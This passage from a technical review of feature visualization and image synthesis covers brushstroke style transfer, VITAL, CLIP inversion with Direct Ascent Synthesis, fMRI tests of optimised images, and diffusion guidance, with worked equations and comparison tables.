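The evidence that people recognise the drawings is more limited. White showed twelve students pairs of drawings from four classes and asked them to choose between "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" and "starfish", and all of them answered every question correctly. But the four classes look very different, and *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* calls the images barely recognisable. The students might have done much worse without a list of answers.

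Gradients can also control strokes if the program that draws them is differentiable. Kotovenko, Wright and colleagues, in *Rethinking Style Transfer*, kept the usual content and style losses but optimised brushstrokes instead of pixels. Each stroke has 12 parameters for its location, colour, width and shape. The shape is a quadratic Bézier curve, which three points define:

*B*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²*P*₀ + 2(1 − *t*)*tP*₁ + *t*²*P*₂, for *t* from 0 to 1.

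The curve starts at *P*₀, bends towards *P*₁ and ends at *P*₂. If the points are (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 0), for example, the curve passes through (1, 1) at *t* = ½.

The program draws the strokes as follows:

1. Sample points along each curve and find the distance from each pixel to the nearest of them.
2. Colour the pixels whose distance is smaller than the stroke's width.
3. Where strokes overlap, use the colour of the stroke nearest to the pixel.

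The last two steps involve yes-or-no decisions, which would give no useful gradient, so the program replaces them with smooth approximations. It also compares each pixel only with nearby strokes to save memory.

An image made of 5,000 strokes has 60,000 parameters, compared with the 786,432 pixel values of a 512 by 512 image. More importantly, a gradient step can move a whole stroke sideways, while pixel optimisation has to fade it out in one place and build it up in another. A user can also draw curves on the photograph to direct the flow of the strokes. Finally, ordinary style transfer on the pixels blends the strokes and adds texture.

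A classifier trained to recognise artists assigned 59 percent of the brushstroke images to the intended artist, compared with 39 percent for the original pixel method and 69 percent for real paintings. Ten people shown small crops mistook 27 percent of the brushstroke images for real art, compared with 14 percent for the pixel method. These tests measure resemblance to an artist's work, not how well the scene was preserved. Kotovenko and colleagues did not try to maximise a unit's activation, but their drawing program can pass gradients from any objective back to the strokes, so an activation objective could control them as well.

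A small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) can replace the brush. It takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, and the program optimises the network's weights. In a minimal example with one weight, *w*, the brightness at horizontal position *u* is ½ + ½ sin(*wu*). Changing *w* alters the width of every stripe at once, so the program cannot adjust one pixel on its own. A real CPPN has many more weights, but neighbouring pixels still have similar colours.

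*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* used CPPNs to maximise the activations of units in a recognition network and obtained smooth images that look a little like paintings made with light. Deeper CPPNs produced finer detail. The same weights can produce an image at any resolution, and gradually changing one image's weights into another's creates an animation. The look depends on the CPPN's architecture, so the method has a distinctive style but no simple way to match a chosen painting.

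### Using style statistics to find different facets

Style transfer can also help with interpretation. *Feature Visualization* used Gram matrices in the term that makes several images of the same unit differ. If *G*ₐ is the Gram matrix of image *a*, written out as one long vector, the diversity term is

*C*_diversity = −Σₐ Σ_(*b*≠*a*) (*G*ₐ · *G*_*b*)/(‖*G*ₐ‖ ‖*G*_*b*‖).

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices. It is 1 if the matrices have the same proportions and 0 if the two images activate entirely different channels. The program maximises this term together with the unit's activation, and maximising the term lowers the cosines.

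The Gram matrix ignores position, so the program cannot make two images count as different just by moving the same motif. The images have to activate different combinations of channels.

The diversity term revealed four kinds of curve for one GoogLeNet unit and several kinds of ball for another. But it can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, and the differences between images may not follow natural categories. The images for the ball unit, for example, did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. *Feature Visualization* also suggests forcing a unit's pattern to appear in different styles, which would be the joint objective without its content term.

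### VITAL

VITAL, the alternative to MACO that matches activation distributions, goes further because its main loss works like a style loss. Görgün and colleagues usually take 50 reference images, sort their activations in each channel, and average the sorted values. They then compare these averages with the sorted activations of the new image, a method called sort-matching that is also used in style transfer. In most experiments they match five layers, and they add small penalties for total variation and large pixel values.

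The references for a class are random training photographs of that class. The references for a hidden neuron are small patches that strongly activate it, taken from different photographs.

Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its relevance to the target neuron. They estimate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target, dividing its activation among the neurons that contributed to it. For example, patches that activate a bird's-beak detector may also show grass. If a grass channel has an activation of 6 but a relevance of 0, its weighted activation is 0, so including grass does not improve the new image's score.

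Relevance weighting can make images harder to recognise when the target is a whole class. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighting left mainly the cap and the spore colour. This may show more accurately what the classifier uses, but people also rely on the stem. Görgün and colleagues therefore used relevance weighting mainly for hidden neurons.

They compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, another method that uses feature statistics. One measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distributions of network features in generated images and photographs, with lower values indicating a closer match. Another was the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which also makes text-guided synthesis possible. CLIP had to name the class shown in each image:

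| Images | FID, ResNet50 | CLIP accuracy, ResNet50 | CLIP accuracy, ConvNeXt | CLIP accuracy, ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 422 | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| MACO | 361 | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| DeepInversion | 36 | 30% | Not tested | Not tested |
| VITAL | 59 | 67% | 64% | 68% |
| Photographs | Not applicable | 69% | 66% | 65% |

The FID favours methods that match feature statistics, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge. The CLIP results are more convincing, because CLIP was not used to make the images.

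For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues measured how often an optimised image activated the neuron more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activated it most. VITAL's images did so 56 percent of the time, MACO's 26 percent and the Fourier method's 31 percent. VITAL's images therefore activate neurons about as strongly as these photographs do, as expected of a method that tries to match them. The low Fourier score is more surprising, since Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations activated ResNet-50 units much more strongly than photographs did. The score may be low because Görgün and colleagues ran the Fourier method with MACO's random crops and noise instead of its original transformations.

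In the user study, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well images matched patches that activated a hidden neuron, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task favoured VITAL because it constructs its images from such patches. The third was a fairer test, and the typical description of a VITAL image was clearly closer in meaning to the correct class than descriptions of the other methods' images.

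In a second study, 42 people saw visualizations and predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph. For nine hidden neurons, they were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the Fourier method. For four classes, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100 percent. These differences are only suggestive because the study tested so few neurons and classes.

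VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, including the time to analyse the references. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds, and DeepInversion takes one to three minutes. For hidden neurons, VITAL takes two to three minutes.

The main objection to VITAL is that its images depend on which references the researcher chooses. In Görgün and colleagues' own experiments, using five reference photographs per class instead of 50 lowered CLIP's accuracy on the ResNet50 images from 67 to 58 percent. Adding 5, 10 or 20 photographs from outside the class lowered it to 61, 56 and 47 percent, respectively. Yet ResNet50 itself assigned at least 99.8 percent of these images to the intended class, so a researcher could not have detected the bad references from its predictions.

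The layer weights also affect the image. For class images from DenseNet121, the last block had a hundred times the weight of the others, and for ConvNeXt the first block had ten times the weight. Zhou and colleagues argue that regularisation in activation maximisation methods, in which they include VITAL, can pull images away from the natural distribution. VITAL does not quite fit that category because it matches activations instead of maximising them, but hand-set weights could well introduce this kind of bias.

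VITAL also has a weakness that comes from style statistics, which do not record where things are in an image. It did poorly on complex scenes such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and it gave a Persian cat an unrealistic structure. Some classes, including "scorpion" in one vision transformer, were not clearly visible.

### A hypothesis about human art

Evans proposed sensory optimization mainly as a way to think about human art. Understanding stylised pictures might require abilities specific to art, such as an innate art instinct or a learned visual language, or general abilities such as recognising objects might be enough. Evans's hypothesis, which supports the second view, is that any system with human-level visual recognition can understand and create basic visual art if it can perform sensory optimization, and that people can perform sensory optimization. "Basic visual art" roughly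 means stylised, expressive depictions in a physical medium.

In the 1960s, two professors raised their son without pictures until he was 19 months old, apart from some brief accidental exposure. When they then showed him line drawings, he recognised the objects immediately. The ImageNet classifiers behind DeepDream and style transfer are roughly comparable to this child, because they were trained on photographs and had seen very little art. People can still use them to make images with some of art's basic properties.

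People cannot follow a gradient through their own visual systems, so Evans suggests that they search by trial and error, one stroke at a time. They speed up the search by planning, using techniques such as linear perspective, and learning from others. They may not know how strongly their neurons respond, but they can judge whether an ear looks typical, or whether stripes help to identify a tiger. The search can also extend over many artists, as when medieval painters made small changes to earlier Madonnas.

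Evans acknowledges that optimised images lack coherence, emotional expression and new styles, but expects better recognition systems and training data with emotional and aesthetic labels to help. Conveying ideas or first-hand experience, such as what a particular war was like, seems harder. Photographs already share some properties of pictures, because they are flat, static and processed for human viewers, so training a network on shaky binocular video would be a better test.

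Evans also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong as *Neural nets as a model for how humans make and understand visual art* (2019), where two commenters raised further objections. Vaniver argued that people and networks produce images in very different ways. Artistic concepts such as perspective have a long history, and many works, such as cave paintings probably designed to be seen by moving firelight, depend on their medium. People may also understand stick figures because they have used them to communicate, not because they can recognise objects.

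Evans agreed that the medium matters and that practice with stick figures probably helps. But people also quickly learn to read unfamiliar styles of abstract drawing, which suggests that their general visual abilities are very flexible. This reply is reasonable, though it leaves open how much of that flexibility comes from a lifetime of looking at pictures.

Charlie Steiner's main objection was that the model covers only part of what people call art, much of which is social or linguistic, or depends on the audience's thinking. A search for strong activations would not explain why Kandinsky painted things that could be objects but are not. Steiner also suspected that people had in effect trained DeepDream to make art by repeatedly adjusting its settings.

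Evans replied that the model is meant to capture some key properties of art, and that reproducing every property would probably require human-level general intelligence. One could make an abstract picture by maximising early-layer features within a chosen style, while weakly activating labels such as "river" or "stairs" to suggest objects. Evans also pointed out that DeepDream's smoothness constraint is very simple and quite unlike training on art.

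Steiner's point about settings still has some merit. Gatys and colleagues chose their style layers, pooling method and loss weights partly because the results looked appealing, so human taste influenced the images even though the network had learned from photographs. These images are therefore better evidence that recognition can guide art-making than that a network would produce art without human help.

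### Testing optimised images on the human brain

If images can be optimised for the human visual system, they should produce predictable responses in the brain. Shinkle and Lescroart tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

Shinkle and Lescroart used recordings of brain activity from people watching two hours of film clips. They ran the same clips through Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and extracted about 78,000 numbers per frame from 21 of its layers. They then fitted a regression to predict the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from these numbers. The regression weights work like an extra layer on the network, so a program can maximise a predicted brain response in the same way as any other activation. Shinkle and Lescroart did this with a Fourier parameterisation, random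 transformations and 2,500 optimisation steps.

Brain regions share many preferences, so before an image was optimised for a region, that region's weights were standardised and the average weights of all five tested regions were subtracted. This favours the features that distinguish the region from the others. The images for the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds strongly to faces, contained recognisable parts of faces, and those for a scene-selective region looked like scenes.

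Shinkle and Lescroart then showed the images to people in a scanner. In the first two participants, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant but only in the FFA for the other. They also made images from the averaged predictions for four people and showed these images to four others. Three of the five regions, including the FFA, responded significantly more to their own images.

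This is good evidence that a recognition network can help to design images that selectively activate parts of the human visual system, even in people whose brain responses did not guide the design. The study does not show that the images were superstimuli, because it compared them with images made for other regions, not with natural photographs. It also did not involve artistic style, aesthetic judgements or drawing.

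*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) compared an optimised image with a portrait photograph and found that the optimised image raised the predicted response of the FFA about four times as much. However, these responses were a computer model's predictions, not measurements from a person in a scanner, and optimisation may have exploited errors in the model.

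## Generating images with a recognition network alone

Adjusting an image by gradient steps through a recognition network can produce a recognisable tiger or teapot. Either the network contains a lot of information about how things look, or much of the image's structure comes from the start image, the parameterisation and the random transformations.

### What recognition leaves out

A classifier estimates *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of class *y* given image *x*. A generator needs *P*(*x* | *y*), which describes how common each image is within a class. Bayes' rule connects the two:

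*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*)*P*(*y*) / Σ_*c* *P*(*x* | *c*)*P*(*c*).

Suppose bananas and lemons are the only classes and are equally common. If an image has a probability density of 0.004 among bananas and 0.001 among lemons, the classifier should give "banana" a probability of 0.8. It should also give 0.8 for a bizarre image whose density is a million times lower in both classes. Even a perfect classifier may therefore contain no information about which images are plausible.

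Real classifiers can need even less information from an image, because they can rely on shortcuts such as a typical background. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers built from generative models, which have to account for the whole image. Pretraining an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs made it more robust on a face dataset, but did not significantly close the gap with a generative classifier trained from scratch.

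Deep layers also discard much of an image's appearance. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two decoders that rebuild photographs from the features of frozen recognition networks. The decoder from an earlier system used the last layer. It reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 18.09 decibels and in one example turned a grey hat red. The paper's own decoder used an early layer and reached 30.25 decibels with about a fifth of the parameters. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in squared error, so the earlier decoder's squared error was about 16 times as large.

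A recognisable image made without a trained decoder is therefore informative. The network could have learned its task without storing what the image shows.

### Synthesis with an adversarially trained classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a network trained to resist small, harmful changes to its input. To make an image of class *y*, their program draws a start image *x*₀ and solves

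*x* = argmin over ‖*x*′ − *x*₀‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x*′, *y*),

where *L* is the classification loss. For ImageNet they used 60 steps and *ε* = 40. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that length alters each value by about 0.1 if it is spread evenly, which is 13 times the limit used in training.

To make a start image for each class, Santurkar and colleagues shrank the class's training photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, fitted a Gaussian distribution to them and enlarged a random sample from it. Unlike plain noise, this image already has colours and a coarse layout typical of the class.

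With small changes, the same loop performs several other tasks:

| Task | Start image | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap | A photograph with a blanked-out square | Raise the class score and penalise changes outside the square |
| Turn a horse into a zebra | A photograph of a horse | Raise the "zebra" score |
| Enlarge a small picture | A crude enlargement | Raise the class score while staying close to the start |
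| Turn a sketch into a picture | A hand-drawn animal | Raise the score for that animal |
| Paint a feature, such as grass | A photograph with a marked region | Raise one activation and penalise changes outside the region |

Santurkar and colleagues mostly showed randomly chosen results and also measured image quality. On ImageNet, their images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images cover many classes. But their FID, for which lower is better, was 36.0, compared with BigGAN's 7.4. Shi and colleagues' trained generator has since reached an FID of 1.74.

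Santurkar and colleagues convincingly attribute the contradictory scores to their images being essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often fool other networks too, so the classifier behind the Inception Score classifies them with high confidence. The FID compares whole distributions of features, and a good score is harder to get this way.

The other tasks had mixed results. Enlarging pictures eightfold gave a PSNR of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a reduction in squared error of only about 5 percent. Some of the filled-in gaps were clearly wrong. One classifier, trained on horses and zebras for a different kind of robustness, seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and following its gradient did not turn zebras into plausible horses.

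The ImageNet classifier was only 45 percent accurate, so making recognisable images does not require highly accurate recognition. More recent work adds generation to the training objective. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Diao and Hong, 2025) trains one model on the joint probability of ordinary and adversarial images to make it accurate, robust and able to generate images. Because generation is part of its training, its images are not evidence of what recognition training alone provides.

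### CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, replaces a fixed list of classes with text. It has an image encoder *V* and a text encoder *T*, which convert an image and a caption into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. In the common ViT-B/32 version, each embedding has 512 numbers. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings measures how well the image and caption match.

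OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. Within each batch, training raises the similarity between every image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions. Identifying the animal is enough to match images to captions if a batch contains one dog and one cat, but if it contains several dogs, the encoders must also represent the breed, the setting or what the dog is doing.

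This may be why CLIP retains more about an image than an ordinary classifier does. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) used a diffusion model to help reconstruct images from a network's features, and found CLIP much easier to invert than a classifier at the same depth.

An image can still match a caption under CLIP when the relation between its objects is wrong. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) optimised an image for "A big dog chasing a small kitten" and got a big kitten chasing a small dog.

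The program starts from noise and maximises the cosine similarity between the image and a text prompt. It applies random rotations, scalings, colour changes and noise, and penalises total variation. It enlarges the image from 64 to 128 and then 224 pixels during the 3,400 steps. The results were often recognisable but had visible artefacts.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use a different parameterisation. Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS) represents an image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single coloured pixel to a full grid of 224 by 224. If *P*ᵣ is the component with *r* by *r* pixels and "up" enlarges it to full size, the image is

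*x* = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ up(*P*ᵣ)).

The rescaled tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5 (mid-grey), a sum of 1 gives 0.88, and a sum of 3 gives 0.998.

To make an image from a text prompt, the program works as follows:

1. Convert the prompt into a target embedding with each CLIP model's text encoder.
2. Enlarge all the components, add them up and apply tanh.
3. Make 32 copies of the image, shift each one at random and add random noise.
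4. Run the copies through the image encoders and average their cosine similarity to the targets.
5. Send the gradient back to every component, update them all with a learning rate of 0.2, and return to step 2.

The program stops after 100 steps. Using several CLIP models at once discourages patterns that only one of them responds to. A picture's embedding can replace the text as the target.

If the stack includes every size from 1 to 224, it has 11.3 million adjustable numbers, about 75 times the number of pixel values in the image. It can therefore represent almost any image, including adversarial noise. Like the scaled Fourier coefficients described earlier, the stack changes which patterns grow fastest.

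A row of four pixels shows how. Suppose three components hold one, two and four numbers, and that enlarging them simply repeats each number. A plain gradient step of size 1 then changes the first pixel as follows:

| Pixel gradient | From the one-number component | From the two-number component | From the four-number component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
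| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient for the single number is the sum of all four pixel gradients, so overall brightness changes seven times as fast as the finest stripes. Even if the gradient were pure noise, with equal strength in all three patterns, one step would give them energies in the ratio 49 to 9 to 1.

The stack favours low frequencies whatever network supplies the gradient, which weakens one of Fort and Whitaker's main pieces of evidence. They found that power in the images' spectrum falls roughly as 1/*f*², where *f* is spatial frequency, as it does in photographs, but they did not compare this result with a run using an untrained network or random gradients.

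In their ablation, they removed parts of the method and showed the resulting pictures without scores. The pictures support their claim that ordinary inversion tends towards adversarial patterns and that the multi-resolution sum steers away from them, but readers cannot tell how often this happens.

The evidence for the reconstructions also consists of selected pictures. Fort and Whitaker used a photograph's 512-number embedding as the target and obtained an image with similar content. The embedding places at most 512 independent constraints on 150,528 pixel values, so any image has about 150,000 independent directions in which small changes leave the embedding almost unchanged. Something other than the embedding must therefore determine which of the many possible images results.

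Matching an embedding also does not guarantee matching what people see. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) altered AI-generated paintings by less than 0.05 per pixel value, a change people could barely notice. In one case, this moved the painting's embedding from 0.03 to 0.43 along the direction of greatest variation in a mixed collection of human and AI-generated paintings.

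For style transfer, Fort and Whitaker again show examples, and acknowledge that the results are somewhat subjective. D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, describe a version with two losses. One pulls the image's embedding towards the painting's, and the other, with a weight of 0.5, keeps it close to the photograph's. They conclude from their pictures that this separates style from content. However, both losses use the same embedding, which describes the painting's subject as well as its style. The photograph's layout may survive mainly because the run begins with an exact copy of the photograph.

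### Scores on 10,000 captions

D'Orazio and colleagues also provide the measurements that Fort and Whitaker's paper lacks. They generated images for 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and compared several methods. Their own method, CLIP⁻¹, represents the image as a small network that converts a pixel's coordinates into its colour, much like a CPPN. Different layers control different frequencies, and the program shifts the highest learning rate from the low-frequency layers to the high-frequency ones.

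The full version of CLIP⁻¹ also uses real images. It starts from a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, rotates the text embedding toward image embeddings, and keeps the result's embedding near those of eight similar photographs. The plain version starts from random weights and uses none of these aids.

| Method | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 5.7 |
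| Pixel inversion, as in Kazemi and colleagues' work | 140.1 | 4.8 |
| DAS, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 8.4 |
| CLIP⁻¹, plain | 92.7 | 9.5 |
| CLIP⁻¹, full | 72.5 | 9.5 |
| GLIDE, a trained diffusion model | 12.2 | Not reported |

On this test, DAS with one model produced less realistic images than the older pixel method, as measured by FID, though its Inception Score was slightly higher. All the methods without a trained generator scored far worse than GLIDE, a 2021 model. Attractive examples of DAS therefore make its typical output seem better than it is. D'Orazio and colleagues ran these comparisons to evaluate their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

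DAS images also varied little. When D'Orazio and colleagues ran the same prompt repeatedly, the variance of the pixel values was 0.006 for DAS and 0.045 for CLIP⁻¹. The CLIP⁻¹ value was close to that of natural images. A model of how tigers look should produce many different tigers, but maximising a similarity score tends to produce nearly the same one each time.

### Where the structure comes from

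Fort and Whitaker conclude that recognition networks contain much richer generative knowledge than researchers had realised. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule helps to separate two parts of that claim:

log *P*(*x* | *y*) = log *P*(*y* | *x*) + log *P*(*x*) − log *P*(*y*).

The first term on the right measures how well an image fits the prompt, and a recognition network can estimate it. The second measures how plausible the image is regardless of the prompt. In DAS, the multi-resolution sum, the shifts and the noise may substitute for the second term.

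There is good evidence that the network determines the subject of the image. The components and shifts are the same for every prompt, so they cannot determine whether the image shows a tiger or a castle. When Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 percent of them as men. Neither the prompt nor the image prior specifies a gender, so the preference for men must come from CLIP. The second model could share this bias, but it labelled nearly all the images correctly when the prompt specified a gender.

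The quality of the images also depends on the network. Kazemi and colleagues applied the same procedure to three CLIP models of the same type and got much poorer images from the two trained on 12 million and 15 million pictures than from the one trained on 400 million. Both this comparison and Fort and Whitaker's remark that some CLIP models generate poor images are based on example pictures.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They applied DAS to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the activations in one layer, subtracted the average for 100 other words, and optimised an image to produce activations in the resulting direction. They then asked GPT-5, which had no part in the optimisation, what the image showed.

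When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70 percent of the seasons in images made from layer 1, although guessing among only four seasons would already give 25 percent. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals. Success fell in the middle layers although the multi-resolution sum stayed the same, which suggests that the network's representations matter. The comparison is imperfect because Wybitul and colleagues used different settings for some layers. They also favoured the centre of the image, which encourages a single central object whatever the network contains.

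The evidence that CLIP supplies general realism is much weaker. Pixel inversion had the highest similarity to the captions of any method D'Orazio and colleagues scored, 61.4 compared with 38.6 for full CLIP⁻¹. But its FID was almost twice as high, which indicates less realistic images. If CLIP's similarity also measured plausibility, images that matched their captions better should have been more realistic.

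Changing the parameterisation had large effects. In a smaller test with 1,000 captions, removing the coarse-to-fine schedule from CLIP⁻¹ raised the FID from 107.1 to 185.1 and produced stripes early in the run. A variant labelled as lacking both the schedule and the rotation of the text embedding had an FID of only 111.3, but D'Orazio and colleagues discuss it as if it lacked only the rotation, so the label may be wrong.

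The plain version of CLIP⁻¹ also did much better than DAS with a CLIP model of the same size. The two methods differed in several ways, including the number of steps and the augmentations, but the comparison shows that image quality can vary a lot without a better recognition network.

These results support a narrower claim than Fort and Whitaker's. CLIP contains a lot of information about what makes a tiger look different from other things, including its shape and texture. Nobody has shown that it also contains a good model of what photographs look like in general. The other parts of the procedure probably supply much of the images' smoothness and natural spectrum.

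### An experiment to separate the sources

A direct test would vary the network and the image prior independently. It could use three networks with the same architecture: an ordinary CLIP model, one trained on the same pictures with their captions shuffled, and one with random weights. Shuffling the captions would keep the natural images in training but prevent the model from learning which words go with them. The random network would show what the architecture contributes, which may be considerable, since a VGG with random weights can transfer style.

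The researchers would pair each network with three parameterisations (pixels, scaled Fourier coefficients and the DAS sum), with and without random shifts and noise, making 18 combinations. The shuffled and random networks don't match text prompts to images, so the targets should be the embeddings of photographs. The researchers should tune the learning rate for each combination on separate photographs, so that none fails just because its steps are the wrong size.

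With 200 target photographs, the experiment would produce 3,600 images. People would choose the subject of each image from ten options, without knowing how the program had made it, and a program would measure its spectrum. The possible results have different implications:

| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| People recognise subjects only with ordinary CLIP | The subject depends on what CLIP learned from matching images and captions |
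| People also recognise subjects with random weights | The architecture preserves enough of the target photograph without training |
| The DAS sum gives a natural spectrum with random weights | The spectrum is not evidence of learned knowledge |
| Ordinary CLIP gives a natural spectrum with pixels and no shifts or noise | The network itself contains information about natural image statistics |
| Only ordinary CLIP with the DAS sum gives recognisable images | The network and the parameterisation are both necessary |

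An easier first step would be to replace the network's gradient with random noise, run the usual 100 steps of DAS and measure the spectrum. The main experiment should include every image in the results and use human judges, because adversarial patterns that raise one network's score can raise another's too.

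## Applying the objectives to trained image generators

A generator, a network trained to produce images, can supply a detailed model of what real pictures look like, which recognition networks mostly lack. Researchers can combine a generator with the content, style and activation objectives in three ways. They can train a network to minimise the content and style losses for any photograph, search for the input that makes an existing generator produce the image that scores best on an objective, or add an objective's gradient to the steps a diffusion model takes to build an image.

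### Training a network to apply a style

The original style transfer method solves a new optimisation problem for every picture. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) moved this work into training. Their stylising network *f* takes a photograph *c* and outputs an image. For one fixed painting *y*, training minimises the average over many photographs of

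*αL*_content(*f*(*c*), *c*) + *βL*_style(*f*(*c*), *y*).

The recognition network that computes the losses stays fixed during training. Backpropagation calculates how each output pixel should change, then continues into the generator *f* and adjusts its weights. After training, stylising a photograph takes one forward pass through *f* and doesn't require gradients or the recognition network.

The drawback is that the network must use the same weights for every photograph. Suppose an image is a single number *x*, the content loss is (*x* − *c*)² and the style loss is (*x* − 4)². Optimising each image separately gives 2.5 for a photograph with *c* = 1 and 3.5 for one with *c* = 3. A simple network that adds the same amount to both photographs has the lowest average loss when it adds 1. This gives 2 and 4, and each total loss is 0.5 higher than with separate optimisation. A real network can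 adapt its changes to the photograph, but it isn't guaranteed to produce the best result for a particular picture.

Johnson and colleagues' network must also be retrained for each painting. AdaIN removed that restriction, and *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) traces the development from AdaIN to networks that use attention to match patches of the photograph with patches of the painting. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, AdaIN and one of these attention networks, AdaAttN, gave more consistent results than the original optimisation, but people rated them lower on average.

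### Searching through a generator's inputs

Many generators turn a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. If *G*(*h*) is the image made from code *h*, a program can keep the generator fixed and look for

*h*\* = argmax [*a*(*G*(*h*)) − *R*(*h*)],

where *a* is the activation and *R* penalises unusual codes. The gradient passes through the recognition network to the pixels and then through the generator to the code.

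Using a generator restricts the search to images that the generator can make. Suppose a unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ from two pixels, and a generator can only produce images of the form (*h*, 0.8*h*), with *h* between 0 and 1. The best image it can produce is (1, 0.8), with an activation of 1.2, whereas optimising the pixels directly gives (1, 0), with an activation of 2. The generator's best image has a bright second pixel, even though this lowers the activation, because the generator always brightens both pixels together.

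Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2016 method of this kind, DGN-AM. Its generator learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from 4,096 activations in one layer of a classifier. It also received GAN training, in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Its visualizations had more natural colours and more coherent objects than those from earlier methods, but they varied little and resembled the photographs that most activated the unit. A follow-up method added a learned prior on the code and a little noise at every step to increase variety.

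VQGAN-CLIP, published in 2022, replaced the unit's activation with CLIP's similarity between the image and a text prompt. According to *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, people used it widely to create and edit images, and soon found that randomly altering the image before scoring it made the optimisation more stable.

The input can also be a prompt. DiffExplainer, a 2025 method, searches for vectors to replace words in the prompt of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Zhou and colleagues argue that this creates a bottleneck, because many visual features are hard to express in a prompt. A related method, DEXTER, uses actual words. For one feature, DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

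### How diffusion sampling works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes a photograph *x*₀ with random noise *ε*:

*x* = √*r* *x*₀ + √(1 − *r*) *ε*.

Here *r* is 1 for a clean photograph and close to 0 for almost pure noise. The network receives *x* and *r* and learns to predict the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image, *x̂*₀. For example, if *r* = 0.25 and the network predicts noise of 0.5 for a pixel with the value 0.7, the estimate is (0.7 − 0.87 × 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.53.

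To make a new image, a program does the following:

1. Start with pure noise.
2. Use the network to estimate the clean image.
3. Combine the estimate with the current image, so that the result contains slightly less noise.
4. Add a small amount of fresh noise, which keeps the samples varied.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise remains.

The early estimates are blurry because many different photographs could have produced the same noisy image. As the noise decreases, the layout becomes clear first, then the details.

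With guidance, each pass also runs the estimate *x̂*₀ through a recognition network, computes the gradient of the chosen objective with respect to the current noisy image, and moves the image slightly along it. The diffusion model then continues from the altered image. The weights of both networks stay fixed, so the same generator can work with any differentiable objective.

### The distribution behind guided sampling

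Feature visualization looks for a single best image. Guided sampling instead draws images from a distribution that favours high activations. Let *p*(*x*) be the distribution of natural images and *s*(*x*) the activation. Zhou and colleagues look for the distribution *q* that stays as close as possible to *p* while reaching an average activation of *m*. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Using the multipliers *β* for the average activation and *λ* for the total probability, the problem is to minimise

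Σ *q*(*x*) log[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] − *β*[Σ *q*(*x*)*s*(*x*) − *m*] + *λ*[Σ *q*(*x*) − 1].

Setting the derivative with respect to each *q*(*x*) to zero gives

log[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] + 1 − *βs*(*x*) + *λ* = 0.

The terms that do not depend on *x* only set the scale, so

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*)).

Taking logarithms and then gradients gives ∇log *q* = ∇log *p* + *β*∇*s*. The diffusion model supplies ∇log *p*, the direction towards more natural images, and the recognition network supplies ∇*s*, the direction towards higher activation. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar rule that combines a step towards the target class, a step towards realistic images and some noise.

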